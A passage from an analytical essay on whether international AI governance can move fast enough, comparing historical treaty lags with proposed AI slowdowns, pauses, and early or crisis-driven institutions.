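AI might help governments negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build and test AI deal-making tools before an acceleration begins. These tools could compare hundreds of proposed amendments or look for terms that every side could accept. After COVID-19, states took 2 years 9 months to prepare for negotiations, and some of that work looks suitable for AI.

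But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human thinking and institutional schedules to remain bottlenecks. They give the example of the US drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason was that it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

International rules have longer waits built in, such as 16 months for a MARPOL amendment and 12 for a change to the International Health Regulations. Negotiating software can't shorten these waits. Governments have to agree beforehand to shorten them, as they did at WHO.

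AI also can't give states a reason to agree when they don't have one. The biological weapons protocol failed even though negotiators had a complete draft. Better wording would probably not have changed the American view that inspectors would fail to catch cheats.

A more promising way to save time is to agree in advance what will trigger action. Chatham House suggests that states define "red lines" that, when crossed, would automatically start procedures such as reporting a threat. The lag after a crisis would then be close to zero for anything the agreement covered, but states would first need time to settle the red lines and argue over who decides whether someone has crossed one.

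### What an extra year or two would buy

Another reply is to slow AI down so that everyone else can catch up. Amodei wrote that a slowdown giving "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants to use the time mainly for research on alignment, or getting models to act as their developers intend. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

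Governments could also use the time he was asking for to negotiate treaties, though that was not his purpose. Delaying a mid-2028 milestone by one year would raise the number of responses that arrive in time from 8 to 11, and delaying it by two years would raise it to 13. For a mid-2030 milestone, either delay would raise the number from 13 to 16. The extra responses include the phase-out of single-hull tankers after the Erika and Prestige spills and, for the later milestone, the health regulations after SARS. A delay of a year or two would therefore help, but many of the completed responses would still come too late.

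The steps that Amodei has since proposed or taken would gain much less time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for US legislation, including that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly stronger model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

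Eli Lifland, whose forecast for an automated coder is mid-2030, put these steps into his group's model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
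| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days (dangerous capabilities in general) | Not given separately |

He stresses that the estimates for the longest wait are very uncertain. They generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He also thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. Even so, adding two months to a mid-2028 deadline would leave time for only one more historical response, the IAEA's special inspections, and North Korea refused the first serious one.

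The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland is less critical and sees value in practising the method, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

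Gaining those years would require an agreement with China, because the US lead is much shorter. Lifland therefore proposes that the United States first pause AI research and development, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, although his own plan also ends with global coordination. Under both plans, some diplomacy must succeed to gain time for further diplomacy. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown and that the Chinese side dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

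Some US politicians think slowing AI down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A US ban would need no treaty, but it would not bind China.

### Found a body, prepare for a crisis, or wait

People who want an international body early can point out that most of the fast responses came from organizations that already existed. An expert group led by one Chinese researcher and one from Cambridge takes this side in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which calls for a system centred on the United Nations, with widely accepted standards "at the earliest opportunity", and notes China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour starting early on institutions for new problems, such as the rights of digital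 beings and claims to resources in space, because some solutions are feasible only before an acceleration.

But a body meant to grow after crises faces two lags, because states must first create it and then strengthen it after a shock. The oil importers had their agency running provisionally in 13 months, and the aviation audits took 14. If an AI body matched both speeds from December 2026 and a crisis came on the day it opened, it would use its new power in March 2029. The nuclear agency took almost four years from Eisenhower's speech to its founding, and the first state accepted its stronger inspections more than six years after the finding on Iraq. At those speeds, an AI body would reach the same point around the start of 2037.

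The plan therefore suits AI reasonably well if the later forecasts are right. If the earlier ones are right, the body would need substantial powers from the start, or rules that tighten automatically, and governments are less likely to accept either before a crisis.

Chatham House puts more weight on preparing for the crisis, because it finds that crises mostly activate existing arrangements rather than create new ones. It recommends drafting treaties in advance, setting up emergency channels between governments, forming joint response teams of experts from allied countries, and giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. Much of this could be ready within months. The plan does not depend on quickly getting binding global rules to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis, which Chatham House considers "decades away at best".

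Anton Leicht doubts that building institutions in advance can work. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that the United States needs little from other countries on AI, that smaller powers lack leverage and that governments disagree about how important AI is. Their views will also keep changing during any long negotiation. He cites the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation and nearly failed once AI became a prominent political issue. An early treaty could lose support the same way before anyone ratified it.

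He expects leaders to make narrow agreements under pressure, after AI has caused a specific problem. The US–China incident channel fits that description well. He admits that hurried deals can be bad and cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning.

His positive examples took years, however. States signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, a little over three years after the First World War ended. The Iran nuclear deal came in 2015, about thirteen years after an opposition group exposed Iran's secret work. If a shock came in December 2026, the same lags would put agreements in early 2030 and late 2039. Leicht could reply that the count should start when the main powers' interests align, since that is when a deal becomes possible. That may explain past agreements better, but governments can't use it to predict whether their interests will align before AI becomes much more dangerous.
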